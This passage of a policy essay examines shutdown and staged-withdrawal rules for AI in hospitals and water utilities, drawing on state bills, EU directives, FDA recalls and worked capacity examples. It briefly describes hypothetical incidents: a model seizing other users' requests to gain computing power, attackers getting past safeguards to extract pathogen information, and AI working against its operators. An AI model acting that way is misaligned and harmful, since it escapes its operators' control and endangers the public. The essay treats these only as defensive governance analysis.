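Montana's SB 212 came from the opposite political direction. It began at the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board. Its main purpose was to stop the government from restricting people's use of computers without a compelling reason. Steve Cobb, who wrote a model policy for this "right to compute" movement, told Pluribus News that SB 1047 particularly worried him.

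The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) originally placed a shutdown duty on the operator. One of its clauses is so close to California's, down to the words "as appropriate", that the drafters probably borrowed it. The legislature removed the duty before enacting the law.

| | As introduced, January 2025 | As enacted, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that control critical infrastructure, wholly or in part | Only "critical" ones, which make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one |
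| Stopping the AI | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Harm from stopping | In a full shutdown, the operator must consider disruption to infrastructure, as appropriate | No requirement |
| Running without the AI | The operator must have a fallback and a plan for continuing, review them every year and test them | No requirement |
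| Risk management policy | Must contain the fallback and the plan | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised standard; the operator writes it after deployment |

The introduced text was the most complete of the American proposals because it combined a switch with a duty to prepare for using it. It required a stop within a "reasonable" time, not instantly, which might mean seconds for a dosing controller and a week for a maintenance forecast.

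Under the enacted law, a utility could comply with a policy that never mentions switching the AI off. The American government's risk management framework for AI, one of the standards named in the law, recommends having a way to deactivate systems that don't work as intended, but the utility only has to consider the framework. It may also be able to argue that the law doesn't apply to its system. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) points out that the law does not define a consequential decision and exempts AI that performs a narrow procedural task. It is unclear whether setting a chlorine dose is a consequential decision or a procedural task.

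Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, requested the amendment that removed the shutdown duty. Neither the Montana Legislature's text of the amendment nor MultiState's account of the change gives a reason, but his other remarks suggest that he found the duty too broad. It covered every AI system in critical infrastructure, and he told the Daily Montanan, in *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, that the state should open the door to AI and then restrict it "in a narrow, detailed way". The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* later praised the enacted clause because it can adapt as best practices evolve, and that flexibility may also have appealed to him.

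He probably did not fear that shutdowns would interrupt essential services. The amendment also deleted the duties to consider disruption and to have a tested fallback, and someone with that fear would have wanted to keep both. Montana is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers weighed an off switch against continuity of service and chose continuity.

Some accounts of the law wrongly report that it includes a shutdown mechanism. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* lists one among the law's safeguards, though the legislature had removed it.

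In the same session, both chambers unanimously passed a bill barring remote use of kill switches in cars and electronic devices without a court order or warrant. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that lawmakers worried about misuse. That worry would apply to SB 1047, which would have left the switch with a distant company, but much less to a switch controlled by the utility's own staff.

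### No dependency may block a safe shutdown

A legal right to stop an AI system has little value if the organisation can no longer work without the system. The safety analysis by Carlucci and colleagues starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid, identifies the dangerous conditions that could lead to them, and turns each condition into a requirement. One such condition is that a deployment creates dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. The corresponding requirement is that no technical or operational dependency may prevent a safe rollback (a return to an earlier version) or an emergency shutdown at any point while the system runs.

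Two further requirements apply if the first fails. If a blocking dependency appears, the organisation must restore its ability to shut the AI down before letting it continue with actions that matter for safety. If the inability to stop the AI has already caused harm, the organisation must stop or isolate it by other means, such as disconnecting it from the network or revoking its credentials, and then remove the dependency before using the system again.

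In a hospital, a technical dependency might be a monitor that receives its data only through the AI software. An operational dependency might be a screening programme with no physician on the rota to read the mammograms. The hospital in Springfield that is replacing its telemetry technicians would have to show who or what would take over if the new system stopped, and do so before the technicians left. The rule makes dependence a reason not to deploy the AI yet, whereas a duty of continuity would make it a reason to keep the AI running.

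The rule rests on reasoning alone, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identify occur in practice. An AI company that suspends a coding agent mostly loses working time. But if a hospital discovers that it cannot safely stop its monitoring AI, the second requirement would make it suspend the AI's safety-related work until it can stop the AI safely, and that suspension would itself be unsafe. The rule is therefore a good condition for deploying an AI system in a hospital, but a much less useful instruction during an incident.

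### The objection that stopping can kill

The main objection to an immediate stop is that it may do more harm than the fault. If a hospital turns off the software that monitors heart rhythms and nobody takes over, a patient's heart may stop unnoticed. A faulty monitor that catches most emergencies would be better than no monitor. At a waterworks, an abrupt stop could leave a dosing pump off and let untreated water reach people's homes.

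Some of the scenarios Carlucci and colleagues describe support the objection. An order to stop can interrupt a task after its destructive half but before its constructive half, leaving things worse than if the task had never begun or had finished. They also count stopping a system that is working normally as a hazard in itself. One unnecessary stop can make staff less willing to order or obey the next, so an operator that uses its switch too freely may find it less effective in an emergency.

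Supporters of the switch can accept all of this and reply that the remedy is a better fallback. Requiring a committee's permission to use the switch, or forbidding its use while the service depends on the AI, doesn't make the AI safer and leaves patients exposed to a faulty system for longer. A fallback reduces the harm of stopping the AI. Operators need one anyway, because the AI can fail without anyone choosing to stop it, as the fracture-detection software did when its hard drives broke. The Montana bill, as introduced, took this approach and required both the switch and a tested plan for working without the AI.

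This reply is convincing as advice for designing and buying AI systems, but a hospital that must keep enough technicians to take over from the AI loses much of the saving that made the AI attractive. Whether operators can keep a fallback working over the years is a separate empirical question.

The reply is much weaker for an operator that has already given up its fallback. If a hospital's monitoring software starts missing emergencies one night, the hospital may be able to switch it off but have nobody trained to watch the screens. It might reasonably leave the faulty system running for a few hours, with nurses checking the patients at highest risk, while it calls in people who can do the work. Supporters of an immediate stop would have to accept this delay, even if they say the hospital should never have got into this position.

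## The case for keeping the service running

One view is that a hospital is right to leave a faulty AI heart monitor on overnight when nobody else can watch the screens, though supporters of an immediate stop see such a hospital as a victim of its own bad planning. A hospital owes its patients care and a utility owes its customers clean water, whether or not they use AI to provide it. If the AI has become part of how they deliver the service, switching it off can injure people, so whoever does it should have reason to think that leaving it on would be worse.

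Suppose 20 patients on a ward have heart emergencies in a month. The monitoring software used to catch 19 of them, but a bad update has reduced that to 16. This is a serious fault, but if nurses on their rounds would notice only 10 without the software, switching it off means missing six more. The hospital should compare the faulty software with nurses' rounds alone, because the working version isn't available.

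Safety engineers are used to the idea that a precaution can do harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) notes that some measures for managing AI risk can also be sources of risk. An off switch is one such measure. The case for keeping the service running still allows operators to use the switch. If a waterworks' dosing model is adding dangerous amounts of chlorine, leaving it on doesn't preserve the service, because people can't drink the water.

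The rules closest to this view cover cyberattacks, disasters and defective medical devices. None requires an operator to keep a faulty AI running, and several require the fallback that supporters of the off switch also want.

### Preparing to run cut off

The American cybersecurity agency CISA launched CI Fortify in May 2026 as a planning programme for a conflict in which attackers target the equipment that runs water, power and transport. CISA tells operators to assume that the internet, telephone networks and suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to their operational technology. It wants them to be able to disconnect that technology from suppliers and from their own office networks while the service continues.

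The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *CISA's “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) lists the steps. An operator first identifies its critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and sets the lowest level of service it may deliver to them in an emergency. It then works out which equipment it needs to meet that target. Finally, it revises its plans so that it can run safely for weeks to months without vendor support, remote monitoring or cloud-hosted tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives Canadian operators a similar figure of up to three months.

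In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and international partners published a technical guide to isolation. It suggests expressing the target in physical units, such as millions of gallons of water a day. A target in gallons leaves the utility free to choose how it treats and pumps the water. If staff can meet the target by hand, the utility satisfies the guidance without AI.

CI Fortify is not about AI, but a utility that follows its guidance must be able to manage for months without cloud-based AI. Any AI service that runs on a supplier's computers would stop working as soon as the utility disconnected itself. A model built into a local controller would keep running, with any fault it had, and the supplier could no longer reach it to make repairs. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, made a similar point about human intruders in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA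 Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, saying that isolation is not enough for an operator that lacks control inside its own network.

The Australian guide also recommends isolating in stages, so that an operator can respond to a growing threat without halting ordinary business too soon. Its example is a fictitious electricity company:

1. The company ends remote workers' access to the operational network.
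2. It ends remote access from inside its own premises.
3. It cuts all links between the operational network and other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other operational networks, including those of its peers.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. The Australian Signals Directorate insists that the company must be able to reach the last stage, and recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency. It also warns that staff will have to do some work manually during isolation.

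The critical customers are the part of the scheme that fits the ILO's test least well. The test is meant to protect the life, safety and health of the population, but CISA's list includes military sites for national defence. A utility could meet its target for a naval base and a hospital while a suburb had no water.

The American Hospital Association (2026) called the programme excellent guidance for its members and described isolation as a way to continue essential services instead of shutting down completely. The programme is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring expects that operators will find it hard to ignore after an incident, when insurers, regulators and courts ask what they had prepared. The firm sells advice on this, but its prediction is reasonable.

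### The European duties

The European Union made continuity a legal duty in December 2022 through two directives, which member states must write into national law. One of them, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, covers every kind of hazard, from floods to sabotage. It gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service, and another month to notify them. The main duties begin ten months after notification, so even if every government kept to the timetable, some organisations will not be bound by those duties until June 2027.

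The European directive defines "essential service" more broadly than the ILO does. It protects economic activities as well as vital functions of society, and its sectors include food production and space. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association, by contrast, has refused to treat damage to trade as grounds for banning a strike. A service's inclusion on a European list therefore does not prove that interrupting it would endanger life. The directive's criteria for a significant disruption are closer to the ILO's reasoning, since governments must consider how many people rely on the service, how long an interruption might last, whether there are alternatives, and whether the area is isolated, such as an island.

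An organisation on the list must assess its risks within nine months of the notice. It must then take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to prevent incidents, limit their consequences and recover from them, and describe these measures in a resilience plan. The organisation must normally notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of an incident that significantly disrupts the service or could do so. The notification cannot increase its liability. That might reassure a manager who has interrupted a service by switching off an AI, although it protects only the reporting and not the decision to switch the AI off.

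The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 13(5) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557*, published in July 2026, give advice on these measures. They encourage organisations to move from only protecting infrastructure to ensuring the continuity of the service, which is the central idea of this view. They also call for operational technology to have manual overrides, with written conditions for when people should take control, so the Commission evidently sees no conflict between continuity and an off switch. But the guidelines also recommend automation as one remedy for human error, and a utility that automates enough tasks may have no staff left who know how to run the plant manually.

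In water supply, the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk AI, including the stop button in Article 14, apply to safety components. The guidelines repeat the Act's definition of these as components that protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the system to function. An AI that a waterworks cannot run without may therefore fall outside the definition, in which case the utility would have no legal right to a stop button for it. However, the European Commission gives AI that controls a power grid as an example in the same paragraph, so it may read the definition more broadly than its wording suggests.

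The second directive, the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), deals with cybersecurity. Its Article 21, which Prighter's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* reproduces, requires organisations to plan for business continuity, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. They must also manage security risks in their dealings with direct suppliers, which would include a company that provides a hospital's AI over the internet.

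Neither directive forbids an operator from switching off an AI. If a utility switched one off and the water stopped, it might well have broken the law, but the offence would be failing to arrange another way to supply water.

### A heart pump that can stop and stays in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide many times whether patients are safer with a defective medical device or without it. It describes its general approach in nonbinding guidance, *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016). The FDA considers how much the device helps and how many patients benefit, how severe and likely the harm is, whether users can detect the fault, what patients would prefer, and what alternatives are available. If a device has high benefit, little risk and no good alternative, the FDA may let patients keep using it while the manufacturer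 fixes the problem.

Two of the guidance's simplified examples show how much the decision to withdraw a faulty product depends on the alternatives. In one, a pregnancy test gives too many false positives. The risk is only moderate, but shops sell plenty of other tests, so the manufacturer withdraws the faulty batches. In the other, a product that hospitals use to check their steam sterilisers does not perform as it should. Removing it would cause an 18-month shortage, and hospitals are already delaying operations. The FDA lets the manufacturer sell the product with new instructions that reduce the risk.

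Abiomed, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, makes the Impella, a small pump that supports a patient's heart when it can't move enough blood by itself. In May 2026 the company warned hospitals that a software error could make the pump's controller restart. When this happens, the screen goes black and the pump stops, and the pump can take up to 75 seconds to return to its previous level. Abiomed had reported one death and two serious injuries associated with the error by late April, according to the FDA's *Heart Pump Controller Correction*. The FDA classified this as the most serious type of recall, but hospitals could keep using the controllers.

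The error occurs when the patient has had almost no pulse of their own for more than 80 minutes, the pump is running above a certain power level, and the pressure in the heart's left ventricle suddenly changes. Replacing the controller doesn't help, because the error will recur on the new one. For patients who are also on a machine that circulates and oxygenates their blood outside the body, staff can run the pump at a lower level, which turns off the calculation that causes the restart. Abiomed is working on a software update for everyone else.

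The FDA published no benefit-risk calculation for this recall, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Removing the controllers would have taken the pump away from every patient to spare a few of them a stop of about a minute. Leaving the controllers in use was still a hard choice, because a stop that long can kill a patient who has no other support.

The year before, the FDA's *Catheter Controller Recall* gave hospitals the opposite instruction about the same product, telling them to quarantine certain controllers that contained the wrong electrical part. Abiomed had also linked that fault to one death. The batch was just 69 controllers, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Safety concern with Johnson & Johnson heart pump controllers*. Hospitals could replace these with controllers without the fault, whereas in 2026 every replacement had the same software error. The number of reported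 deaths was the same, so whether hospitals had a better substitute probably explains much of the difference between the instructions.

The company also made a partial withdrawal. When it found cybersecurity weaknesses in the controllers, it withheld their network connection but left them in clinical use, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall for Johnson & Johnson devices due to cybersecurity risk*.

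These were faults in ordinary software and hardware, and Abiomed could identify what triggered them fairly precisely. Early in an AI incident, a hospital may know only that the alerts look wrong. The FDA treats such uncertainty as a separate factor. In another example from its guidance, a maker of cosmetic devices has not investigated complaints, so nobody knows how dangerous its product is. The FDA sends a formal warning, partly because patients have other options. The decision is much harder when the hospital understands neither the fault nor how to manage without the system, and the FDA's examples don't include such a case.

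### Ohio's compelling interest

The Ohio General Assembly's HB 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, seems at first to support keeping the service running. The first compelling governmental interest the bill lists is the "continued and reliable operation of critical infrastructure facilities".

However, the bill lists continuity of service as a ground on which the government may restrict AI. Like the Montana law, it would stop state agencies and local governments from restricting people's lawful use of computers, including AI, unless the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An agency could presumably cite continuity of service to make a water utility keep its manual controls, or to bar an unreliable dosing system. Nothing in the bill requires a utility to keep an AI running or prevents it from switching one off.

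The bill would also require anyone whose AI controls a critical facility to adopt a risk management policy based on a recognised standard. It does not mention an off switch or a fallback. It exempts AI that performs only procedural or preparatory tasks or carries out decisions a person has already made.

HB 392 is not law. A House committee reported an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page showed in August that neither chamber had passed it. Its supporters have very little time left to get it passed in the 2025–2026 session.

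### An excuse for leaving it on

The main objection to the continuity view is that it creates bad incentives. It can excuse an operator for leaving a dangerous system on, and the operators who prepared least have the strongest excuse. A hospital that has dismissed its telemetry technicians saves their wages and avoids the disruption of a shutdown, while its patients get worse monitoring.

A series of reasonable decisions can also add up to a bad result. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA shares another warning about Impella heart pumps after death* reported six recalls linked to the Impella controller between July 2025 and May 2026, as well as the alert about the software error. Another followed in August, over component failures tied to three deaths and 37 serious injuries. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals could again use their stock while they waited for repairs, to ensure continuity of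 care. Johnson & Johnson says its own audits led to such recalls and that the recalls show its processes are working. Even if that is true, and each decision to keep the controllers in use was right, patients have depended for more than a year on a product with repeated serious faults.

The company that sells a device also has a lot of influence over whether it stays in use. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FDA oversaw 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and that manufacturers had begun all of them voluntarily. The FDA lacked the staff to meet its goal of closing recalls within three months.

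Defenders of continuity can answer that the operator's duty is to maintain the service, not to keep the AI running. A hospital that cannot monitor heart rhythms without its AI has failed in that duty before anything goes wrong, and a regulator should penalise it. Switching off the monitors would penalise the patients, who had no part in dismissing the technicians. The hospital should be able to leave the faulty system on, but only for as long as it takes to arrange something better.

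The FDA's guidance contains a model for this kind of conditional permission. In one example, the maker of a drug-delivery system has poor quality procedures, but its product has a safety feature that no other product offers. The FDA lets it go ahead on condition that it corrects the problems by a set date, contacts every user every 90 days and reports each quarter. A hospital with a faulty monitor would need much shorter deadlines. It might have to bring in technicians by the morning and then report to the regulator.

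This is a good answer if someone enforces the duty to prepare. CI Fortify is voluntary, the main European duties do not yet apply to many organisations, and the FDA is short of staff. An operator with no fallback may therefore get permission to continue and never face the penalty. Fixed deadlines would reduce the problem, because even an understaffed regulator can check whether a date has passed.

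## The case for withdrawing in steps down to an agreed minimum

A hospital that leaves a faulty AI heart monitor on until morning while it calls in technicians is already withdrawing the AI in steps. It could plan those steps beforehand and set a minimum level of care that it must provide at each one. Supporters of an immediate stop would then get one wherever the hospital can manage without the AI, and people who worry about continuity would get the required minimum. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a shutdown mechanism is most useful as part of a wider plan, because stopping is harder when essential services depend on the system.

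### Five ways to restrict a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early and detailed plan for withdrawing an AI model in steps. The plan is for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them over the internet. It addresses catastrophes, such as a model helping someone to design a pathogen, and borrows much of its method from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. It gives a developer five kinds of restriction, which the developer can combine to suit the incident. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent for a hospital or waterworks.

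| Restriction | What a developer could do | Rough equivalent for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Switch off a sepsis score on one ward |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts or actions per hour | Limit how often a controller may change the chlorine dose |
| Features | Filter outputs, or stop the model from acting by itself | Let the software recommend a dose but not set it |
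| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or block access to other software | Keep the software for routine scans but not for emergencies |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut its power or destroy it | Remove the software |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild restrictions, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown. A shutdown can break the software that customers have built on the model, and in some industries people may die as a result. A model is easier to withdraw before anyone relies on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are part of many other products.

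The low threshold for taking mild steps suits a chatbot better than a hospital. In the modelling study, the seemingly mild step of muting sepsis alerts for a few hours removed most of the prediction model's value.

The plan also covers only models whose access the developer controls, so it does not help with a hospital that runs its own copy. Many other hospitals would be hard to include because they use the model indirectly. If a hospital buys note-writing software from a small company, that company is the developer's customer, and the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that these users are harder to identify. A developer that wants to protect hospitals during a shutdown first has to find out which ones depend on its model.

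### Sparing the customers who depend on it

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their plan with three invented incidents. In the mildest, people use a model to run AI agents that undermine a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. The developer caps prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss alternative systems.

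In another incident, a model takes over other customers' requests to gain computing power for a task that one user gave it. About 15% of its answers now have nothing to do with the question. Once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system, and the team shuts the model down for the essential users too.

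Until then, essential users keep their access, but about 15% of the answers they get are still wrong. An ambulance dispatcher who gets an irrelevant answer to one request in seven might do better with a paper list. The exemption preserves essential users' access to the model, but that access is useful only if the model still works well enough to help.

In the third incident, attackers use a leaked rival model to get past a developer's safeguards. The developer's model begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping access open for its pre-approved customers, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack. So it cuts off everyone, and gives safety-critical customers priority in moving to less capable systems or human operators.

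A hospital therefore cannot treat a place on the developer's list as its fallback, because the developer may have to abandon the list when the danger is greatest. O'Brien and colleagues seem to accept this. They want contracts to let the developer impose restrictions and to require customers in critical infrastructure to maintain fallbacks. They add that in some fields it may be wiser to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

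Which customers a shutdown would hurt most, and how, are questions for future research. A developer would have trouble answering them from a distance, and the hospital or utility could answer them better.

### What developers and lawmakers have taken up

Several parts of the plan have since appeared in company policies and proposed laws, though it is unclear whether the paper influenced any of them. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, commits developers who sign it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. Microsoft's internal AI standard, which predates *Deployment corrections* by a year, requires its teams to describe how they would turn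 features off or return to an earlier version, and how long each change would take to reach every user.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, comes closest to the full range of restrictions. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to throttle, suspend or shut down a model after a serious incident. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a way to switch operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The bill had not become law when Perez wrote in October.

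Perez compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and concludes that no leading developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. He did not include xAI, which is an exception. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) allows the company to revoke the accounts involved in an incident and to shut down the whole system temporarily "until we have developed a more targeted response". The commitment is weak, because xAI says only that it may take these steps. The framework also makes no exception for customers who depend on the system.

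O'Brien and colleagues mostly describe starting with a mild restriction and adding stronger ones if it fails. xAI would instead start with a broad stop and narrow it as the company learns more. Starting broadly suits an incident in which nobody yet knows which part of the system is at fault.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides a fast response into three stages. In the first hour, the response team contains the harm by blocking known bad inputs or restricting access, without waiting to learn the cause. Within 24 hours it extends these measures to related problems, and over the following days or weeks it fixes the source. Each stage has written start and end criteria. The team monitors the system closely after each stage, because an AI system can pass a test once and then fail it.

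How quickly to stop may also depend on the kind of incident. For an AI system that is actively working against its operators, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends gradual escalation. Officials would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was over. For accidents he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading, because they act quickly and are easy to reset.

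Gruetzemacher writes about disasters far larger than the failure of a hospital monitor, but the distinction is useful. Most incidents in hospitals and waterworks will probably be accidents, and for those his reasoning would favour stopping the faulty function quickly and bringing it back gradually.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez explains that Anthropic could not apply this narrow restriction because it could not sort its users by nationality. The company therefore shut off both models for all users, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to those if their own software allowed it.

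Access returned in steps. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, reportedly more than 100 institutions. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* noted that Fable 5 was still restricted at that point. Shortly afterwards, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned worldwide.

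The infrastructure organisations probably came first because Mythos 5 is good at finding software flaws that they need to fix, not because patients or water users were suffering without it. The government and Anthropic still drew up a list of critical customers within about two weeks, but a hospital that depended on the model would have needed that list on the first day.

None of these measures specifies what a hospital or utility must keep providing when its AI is off. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to provide a defined minimum service to the people they serve during an AI interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients or maintain water supplies. He takes the idea from climate policy, which includes preparing for damage as well as trying to prevent it. He leaves the level of the minimum to separate rules for each sector.

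### Sorting by function

The ILO's strike rules suggest a way to set that level. Nobody appears to have applied them to AI, so the version below is an extrapolation, and the ILO has not endorsed it.

Hospitals and water supply are both essential services in the strict sense. If the institution's status decided the matter, every AI system in a hospital would count as essential, including the one that sends out bills. The Committee on Freedom of Association avoided this problem with hospital gardeners by looking at the work they do, and an operator can likewise look at each function that its AI supports and ask:

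- What harm follows if the function stops?
- How soon does the harm begin?
- What fallback exists?

The questions are about the function, such as monitoring heart rhythms, not the software that performs it. The answers in the table are illustrative, and each operator would have to replace them with its own.

| Function | Harm if it stops | How soon | Fallback | Response to a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
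| Watching heart rhythms | Missed emergencies | Minutes | Technicians, if the hospital still has them | Bring in staff, then switch off |
| Reading urgent scans | Delayed treatment | Minutes to hours | Radiologists | Switch off; read urgent scans first |
| Reading routine scans | Late diagnoses | Days to weeks | Radiologists, more slowly | Switch off; watch the backlog |
| Setting chlorine doses | Unsafe water | Minutes to hours | Manual dosing, at lower output | Change to manual; draw on storage |
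| Forecasting water demand | Poorly timed pumping | About a day | Past figures and staff's judgment | Switch off |
| Billing | Late payments | Weeks | Clerks | Switch off |

For most functions in the table, the operator can switch off the AI at once. The decision is difficult when harm would begin before the fallback could take over. The operator then has to compare the faulty AI with whatever would be left without it, as on the ward with the faulty heart monitor.

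*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison part of the documentation for an AI system. The catalogue, from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, is meant for developers and auditors. It calls for a written account of the situations that would lead to a full or partial shutdown, including the loss of a single subfunction, and whether the shutdown would be short, longer or permanent. The account must weigh the harm of stopping against the harm of carrying on. The German original appeared in 2021, so the idea of planning partial shutdowns is older than *Deployment corrections*.

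Listing short and permanent shutdowns separately is sensible because a harmless interruption can become dangerous if it lasts. A hospital can do without AI help on routine scans for a day, but after several weeks some of the unread scans will show cancers that have grown in the meantime. The ILO's committees recognised the same effect when they accepted that refuse collection can become essential if a strike lasts long enough.

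An operator would also need something like the ILO's minimum safety service to prevent accidents during the withdrawal. When a waterworks disconnects a dosing controller, somebody has to put the valves in a safe position and find any tasks the software left half finished.

Some functions allow intermediate steps. A waterworks could first narrow the range of chemical doses its AI may choose, then require staff to approve each change, then limit the AI to giving advice, and finally disconnect it. If the AI is obviously overdosing, staff should disconnect it immediately. The intermediate steps are more useful when staff only vaguely suspect a fault, or when they are bringing the AI back after a repair.

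### A waterworks with 80 hours

A hypothetical waterworks stores one day's worth of its town's water in tanks and uses AI to set its chemical doses. The AI begins to behave erratically, so the staff disconnect it and set the doses by hand. This is slower, so the works can treat only 70% of the water the town uses. The tanks supply the other 30%.

The storage lasts for the amount stored divided by the daily shortfall:

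1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.33 days, or 80 hours

The works can therefore disconnect the AI immediately. It then has 80 hours to repair the AI, find more staff or persuade the town to use less water. The figure changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | How long the storage lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 80 hours |
| The utility must keep a quarter of the storage for fighting fires | 60 hours |
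| A heatwave raises demand by 20% | 48 hours |
| Customers use 10% less water | 120 hours |
| Customers use 30% less water | Indefinitely |
| Half of the stored water may be unsafe | 40 hours |

The risk of unsafe water in the tanks is a strong argument for stopping early. Staff can safely disconnect the AI because they have stored water, and a faulty AI can spoil that water. If they hesitate for a day while badly treated water flows into the tanks, they may lose most of their 80 hours of storage.

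Suppose the utility and its regulator have agreed that the town must always receive at least 70% of its usual supply, with the hospital served first. The staff can provide that much by hand for as long as they can keep working. The utility might supply the town in full for 40 hours, using half of the storage, then restrict demand and keep the other half in reserve. It would have to announce the restrictions before the 40 hours ended, because people need time to cut their use.

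Repairing the AI would only partly end the emergency, because the tanks would still be low. They refill only if the works produces more water than the town uses. If its maximum output is 110% of demand, refilling half of the storage takes five days, and refilling all of it takes ten. A second failure during that time would leave the staff with much less than 80 hours. The utility should therefore be more cautious about returning control to the AI while the tanks are low, even though low tanks will make the utility want to hurry.

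### A hospital with three days

A second invented example concerns a hospital that receives 400 scans a day. With help from AI, its radiologists can read them all. Without it, they can read 320, so 80 more scans go unread each day. The hospital has decided that 240 unread scans is the most it can safely carry. If it switches off the AI with no backlog, it reaches the limit in three days:

240 ÷ (400 − 320) = 3

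The hospital can avoid this by postponing 100 routine scans a day. It then receives 300 scans and can read 320. If it starts on the first day, no backlog forms. If it waits until it has 240 unread scans, the backlog shrinks by 20 a day and takes 12 days to clear.

Postponing scans also has drawbacks. Over those 12 days the hospital puts off 1,200 of them, so much of the queue is now patients waiting to be scanned instead of scans waiting to be read. If the hospital can scan and read 450 patients a day once the AI is back, it clears 50 postponed scans a day and needs another 24 days to catch up. Some patients will become sicker while they wait, and their routine scans will become urgent.

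A single limit of 240 is also too crude. It might be safe to leave 240 routine scans unread over a weekend, but leaving one suspected stroke unread for an hour could be disastrous. A realistic minimum would need at least a time limit for reading urgent scans and a limit on how many other scans can go unread.

Switching off only part of the AI could give the hospital more time. Suppose the fault affects one type of scan, and the AI's help with the other types lets the hospital get through 40 more scans a day. If the hospital switches off the AI for the affected type alone, it still falls behind by 40 scans a day and reaches its limit in six days.

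On the first morning, however, the staff may not know which part is faulty. They could switch off all of the AI, test it, and restore the sound parts a day later. The hospital would have 80 unread scans after the first day and 40 more each day after that, so it would reach the limit after five days. That is one day sooner than with a perfectly targeted shutdown, but no patient would depend on a faulty reading in the meantime. xAI describes the same order, with a broad stop first and a narrow one later. The order is reasonable here because the hospital knows beforehand that it can manage a day without the AI.

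### What the minimum is for

Under these minimums, the utility must supply the town with a certain amount of safe water, and the hospital must read its patients' scans in time. Neither minimum specifies the use of AI. AI can provide these services, but so can staff working by hand, simpler software or an arrangement with a neighbouring hospital.

An operator could not use the minimum as an excuse to leave a faulty AI on, because faulty work would not count towards it. If an AI reads 400 scans and nobody can trust the results, the hospital still has to read all 400. To justify leaving a faulty AI on for a particular function, the operator would have to show that it still does more good than harm there and that no available fallback can meet the minimum.

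Operators would have a reason to exaggerate the minimum they need, because a hospital that sets its minimum at 395 scans a day can claim that its AI is indispensable. The Committee of Experts dealt with a similar temptation among employers by limiting minimum services to what is strictly necessary. If somebody outside the hospital checks its answers, the three questions make exaggeration easier to detect, because the hospital would have to explain what would happen to patients if it read only 300 scans a day, and how soon.

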